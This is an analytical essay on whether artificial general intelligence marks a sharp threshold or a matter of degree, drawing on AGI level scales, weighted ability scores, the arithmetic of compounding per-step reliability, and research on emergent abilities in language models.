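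The term AGI makes the line easy to move. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted by gus1365199, thinks the term was more useful when every system was far from AGI. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so anyone can choose a definition after seeing the results. Before its next release, OpenAI could publish a list of jobs, the standard for each, the names of the judges, and the result that would lead it to say that AGI had not arrived.

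## One threshold or many degrees

If OpenAI published such a list and a model passed, people would know that the model met OpenAI's definition. They wouldn't know whether it had overcome an obstacle that stopped earlier models, as the word "barrier" implies, or had just gone a little further than they did.

### The first-step fallacy

The oldest argument for an obstacle is that progress on narrow tasks need not be progress towards general ability. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, called the opposite assumption the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus adopted the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress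 towards landing on the moon. Mitchell sees the same mistake in descriptions of Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution and of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence.

The comparison works because everyone knows that trees have a limited height. A monkey that climbs higher does get closer to the moon, but no tree is much more than a hundred metres tall. The argument therefore holds only if something stops a method before it reaches the goal. Otherwise, small steps would eventually get there. For Dreyfus, the obstacle was common sense, but whether machines could acquire it was the very point in dispute. The first-step fallacy is therefore a good reason not to assume that a path exists, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

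The warning fits Deep Blue, whose chess knowledge was useless for anything else, but not GPT-3. Its successors also start by learning to predict the next word, yet they draft contracts and prove theorems. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. This isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he says language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading. His objection is to how efficiently the models learn, and they could still have the range Agüera y Arcas describes.

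A first step sometimes leads to further progress, and a good early sign is transfer, when a system begins to do things that nobody directly trained it to do. Language models began to show transfer, whereas better chess programs got better only at chess.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single continuum, but they don't propose a threshold either. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are many kinds of goals, and a system may be excellent at one and hopeless at another. They argue that combining these abilities into a single score requires arbitrary choices. One formula might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give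 a very different result.

Some writers call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. That mistake would place the program far below us if intelligence were a single scale, but if intelligence has many dimensions, it shows only a blind spot. People are fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A brilliant result from an AI is equally inconclusive. A high IQ score may indicate a person's other abilities, but only because those abilities tend to go together in people.

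By this reasoning, if Walsh found his trivial task that Astra fails, that would not settle anything about Astra's generality, and neither would a famous proof.

This is convincing about single results but less so about large numbers of them. A café owner with three double bookings a week doesn't care whether the mistakes are strange or familiar. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest looking at how success falls as tasks get harder. Two systems may have the same average score even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails tasks of varying difficulty, including some very easy ones. They count the first as more general, and it is easier to work with because the owner knows which jobs not to give it. But their measure needs a single ranking of tasks by difficulty. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, what is hard for a person may be easy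 for a machine, and no single ranking will suit both.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". On their view, a milder version of the first-step warning still holds, because a system can improve greatly in one dimension without improving in the others.

### Levels and definitions of AGI

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, proposes a scale for grading generality and describes an earlier one by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

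| Level | Morris and colleagues: how well a system performs | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how wide its range is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not AI | No tasks |
| 1 | Emerging: like an unskilled person | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Competent: 50th percentile of skilled adults | A family of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Expert: 90th percentile | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | Virtuoso: 99th percentile | Most kinds of human cognitive task |
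| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | All of them |

Morris and colleagues apply their levels separately to narrow and general systems. They class AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and put the general chatbots of the time at level 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 for range and ChatGPT-3.5 a 3. The two sets of ratings are compatible because a chatbot can do many kinds of tasks but do most of them badly.

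Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade a system's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. Waymo's self-driving car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy (4 to 2) but lower on range (2 to 3), so neither is simply further along.

A level that refers to "most tasks" needs a list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides one. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores rise and fall together in people. Each ability counts for 10%, and 100% in total means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The table converts the paper's score for each ability into a percentage of full marks.

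| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a firm wants help with reports, so it gives each of the first four abilities 20% of the total score and splits the remaining 20% equally among the other six. GPT-5 then scores 79%. A café owner wants a manager who remembers what happened last week, so she gives each of the three kinds of memory 20% and splits the remaining 40% among the other seven abilities. GPT-5 then scores 44%. If the pass mark is 60%, GPT-5 passes the firm's test and fails the café owner's with the same ability scores.

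The method of averaging matters just as much. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. On his figures, GPT-5 gets 58% with an ordinary average, 16% with a geometric mean and 0% with a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. The 16% is somewhat arbitrary because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, and a different number would have given a different result.

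Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. He says that developers "fake persistence" by giving models long inputs or searchable notes. But people keep notes too, and whether a model's notes count depends on whether the definition covers the model alone or the model with its harness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it.

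Still, some comparisons hold under any weighting. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. And because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, GPT-5 fails under any weighting that counts memory storage. Only a lower pass mark could change that result. But 100% is a very demanding standard, and well-educated adults who have forgotten their calculus might not reach it either.

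These scores are from 2025, but newer models are uneven too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society found no generally accepted test of AGI, so it checked Astra against a long list of proposed ones.

### What a vague boundary is good for

A six-year-old clearly isn't an adult and a forty-year-old clearly is, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one. In the same way, AI could cross from narrow to general without any single model having made the difference.

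AlphaGo is clearly a narrow system, and an ordinary adult, who can learn to run a café or look after a baby, is clearly a general one. Today's language models attempt a far wider range of tasks than AlphaGo, but they need much more supervision on an unfamiliar job than a competent adult does. Much of the argument about whether they "are AGI" concerns such intermediate cases, for which the term has no settled use.

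People can agree on a definite line when they need one, as most countries have by setting the voting age at 18. The AGI Society's list includes ten varied tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, with the rule that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Eight is a little arbitrary because seven or nine would have worked as well, but one task would have been too few. This weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, because an arbitrary choice within the grey area doesn't make the clear cases arbitrary.

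The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more precise one. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, repeats Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because it was more useful for science. Carnap judged such a replacement by how well it served its purpose, and thought it made little sense to ask whether it was correct. An employer and a psychologist may therefore need different definitions of AGI.

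But a boundary of this kind is not a barrier. Nothing holds a child back at 17.

### How steady progress can look like a crossing

Suppose an agent handles the café's orders, bookings and rota for a week. The work takes 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the week. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole week succeeds with probability $p^{100}$. The number of steps $H$ that the agent can complete with an overall success rate $s$ is

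$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the one above. The change from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in tests of single steps, but it would turn an agent that usually fails at the whole task into one that usually succeeds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about long tasks in general, and the effect may partly explain why METR's time horizons have grown so fast.

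The owner may also start to behave quite differently. Suppose checking the agent's work costs $40 a week and catches every mistake, while a spoiled week costs $200. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, leaving its work unchecked would cost an average of $127 a week, so the owner checks it. At 99.9%, it would cost $19, so the owner stops checking. The switch comes at about 99.8%. This threshold is real, but it comes from the café's costs, not from any special change inside the model at that point. If a spoiled week cost $2,000, the owner would still be checking at 99.9%.

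In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) describe two software engineers who use the same improving models. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer failures within each interval. As success approaches 100%, this engineer notices less and less improvement. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps seeing gains. The first could reasonably say that progress had levelled off, and the second that it hadn't slowed. Fogelson and colleagues also estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation, which makes scale alone an inefficient way to improve reliability.

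The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, but earlier mistakes can also make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends separating these effects. An agent that fixes 80% of single bugs should fix four in a row about 41% of the time, so only a score well below 41% would suggest a special difficulty with long work.

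The paper cites ChainSWE, a test of 304 software problems arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each problem from a correct version of the software, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Something beyond simple compounding made the later work harder. This difficulty may not be unique to machines, since programmers also struggle with code they have already damaged, and the figures don't include a human comparison.

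### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about what happens as language models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that small models did no better than chance at some tasks, including multi-step reasoning, while models above a certain size did far better. If so, abilities would have thresholds.

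A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 80% to 98%, its score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 82%. This is the same arithmetic as in the café's week. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a pass mark can have a similar effect, because it hides a gradual rise in quality until many attempts are close to the mark. The ARC-AGI-3 formula also exaggerates late progress.

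This explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence that a model can gain an ability suddenly, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied small language models of five sizes, with ten copies of each size, each started from different random settings. In one task, the model saw a list of numbers, then most of the same list again, and had to supply the next number. The researchers tracked the probability it gave to the right answer, which is a continuous measure. It stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Different copies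 made the jump at different times, and some of the smallest never did, but all copies of the two largest sizes learned the task.

To find the cause, the researchers examined attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it draws on when it predicts the next one. They took the attention patterns from just after the jump and put them into the version of the model from just before it. The earlier version then showed most of the ability, so it had mainly been missing the right attention pattern.

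These models are tiny by current standards, and copying a list is much simpler than running a shop. But the result suggests how both sides could be partly right. If a large model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a random time, its average performance will rise smoothly. That would fit Brockman's remark about AGI coming in bits and pieces, and it gives no reason to expect general ability to arrive all at once.

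### What a real barrier would predict

If the lack of some feature, such as a stated goal, is a real barrier, then machines should fail at all tasks without that feature until they become able to do them all at about the same time. Hofstadter made this kind of prediction about chess, expecting that a program able to beat anyone at it would also be able to do much else. Machines mastered chess without gaining those other abilities, so the obstacle at chess was different from the obstacle at conversation.

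Dreyfus's non-formal area is a better candidate. For decades, programs with handwritten rules struggled to translate, solve riddles and recognize varied patterns. Then, within roughly ten years, neural networks that learn from examples succeeded at these tasks. That rapid change is consistent with a barrier, but only for handwritten rules. Cheaper computing and larger datasets arrived in the same period and may partly explain the timing.

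METR's data on messy tasks look more like a matter of degree, since models improved about as fast on those as on tidier ones.

Overall scores also rise gradually. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 a year later, in eight steps, the largest just over three points. In people, too, mental abilities tend to be correlated, and psychologists call what they share *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people debating general AI have largely ignored this research. But an index of benchmarks can't rule out a barrier, because averaging over many tasks can hide a jump in a few of them. The index also includes few tasks that come without a goal and a scoring rule.

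A better test would use pairs of tasks. Researchers could take 200 jobs from many fields and write two versions of each, one with the goal stated and one where the worker has to find it out by asking or looking around. Both versions should take a skilled person about the same time. Graders would give partial credit, so that a pass mark couldn't create a false jump, and every major model of the past few years would attempt them all. The results might look like one of these invented patterns:

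| | Oldest model | Second | Third | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Goal not stated, if there is a barrier | 3% | 4% | 5% | 70% |
| Goal not stated, if it is a matter of degree | 15% | 30% | 50% | 65% |

The jump would also have to appear in most of the fields at about the same time. If café work improved with the second model, architecture with the third and law with the newest, the difficulty would come from the individual fields, not from the missing goal.

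Even a simultaneous jump might only mean that the developer had trained the newest model on all these fields at once. To check, researchers could take a model that does badly when goals are unstated, train it to work them out in half of the fields, and test it on the rest. If it had learned to get past an obstacle shared by all the fields, it should improve in law after practising only on cafés and houses.
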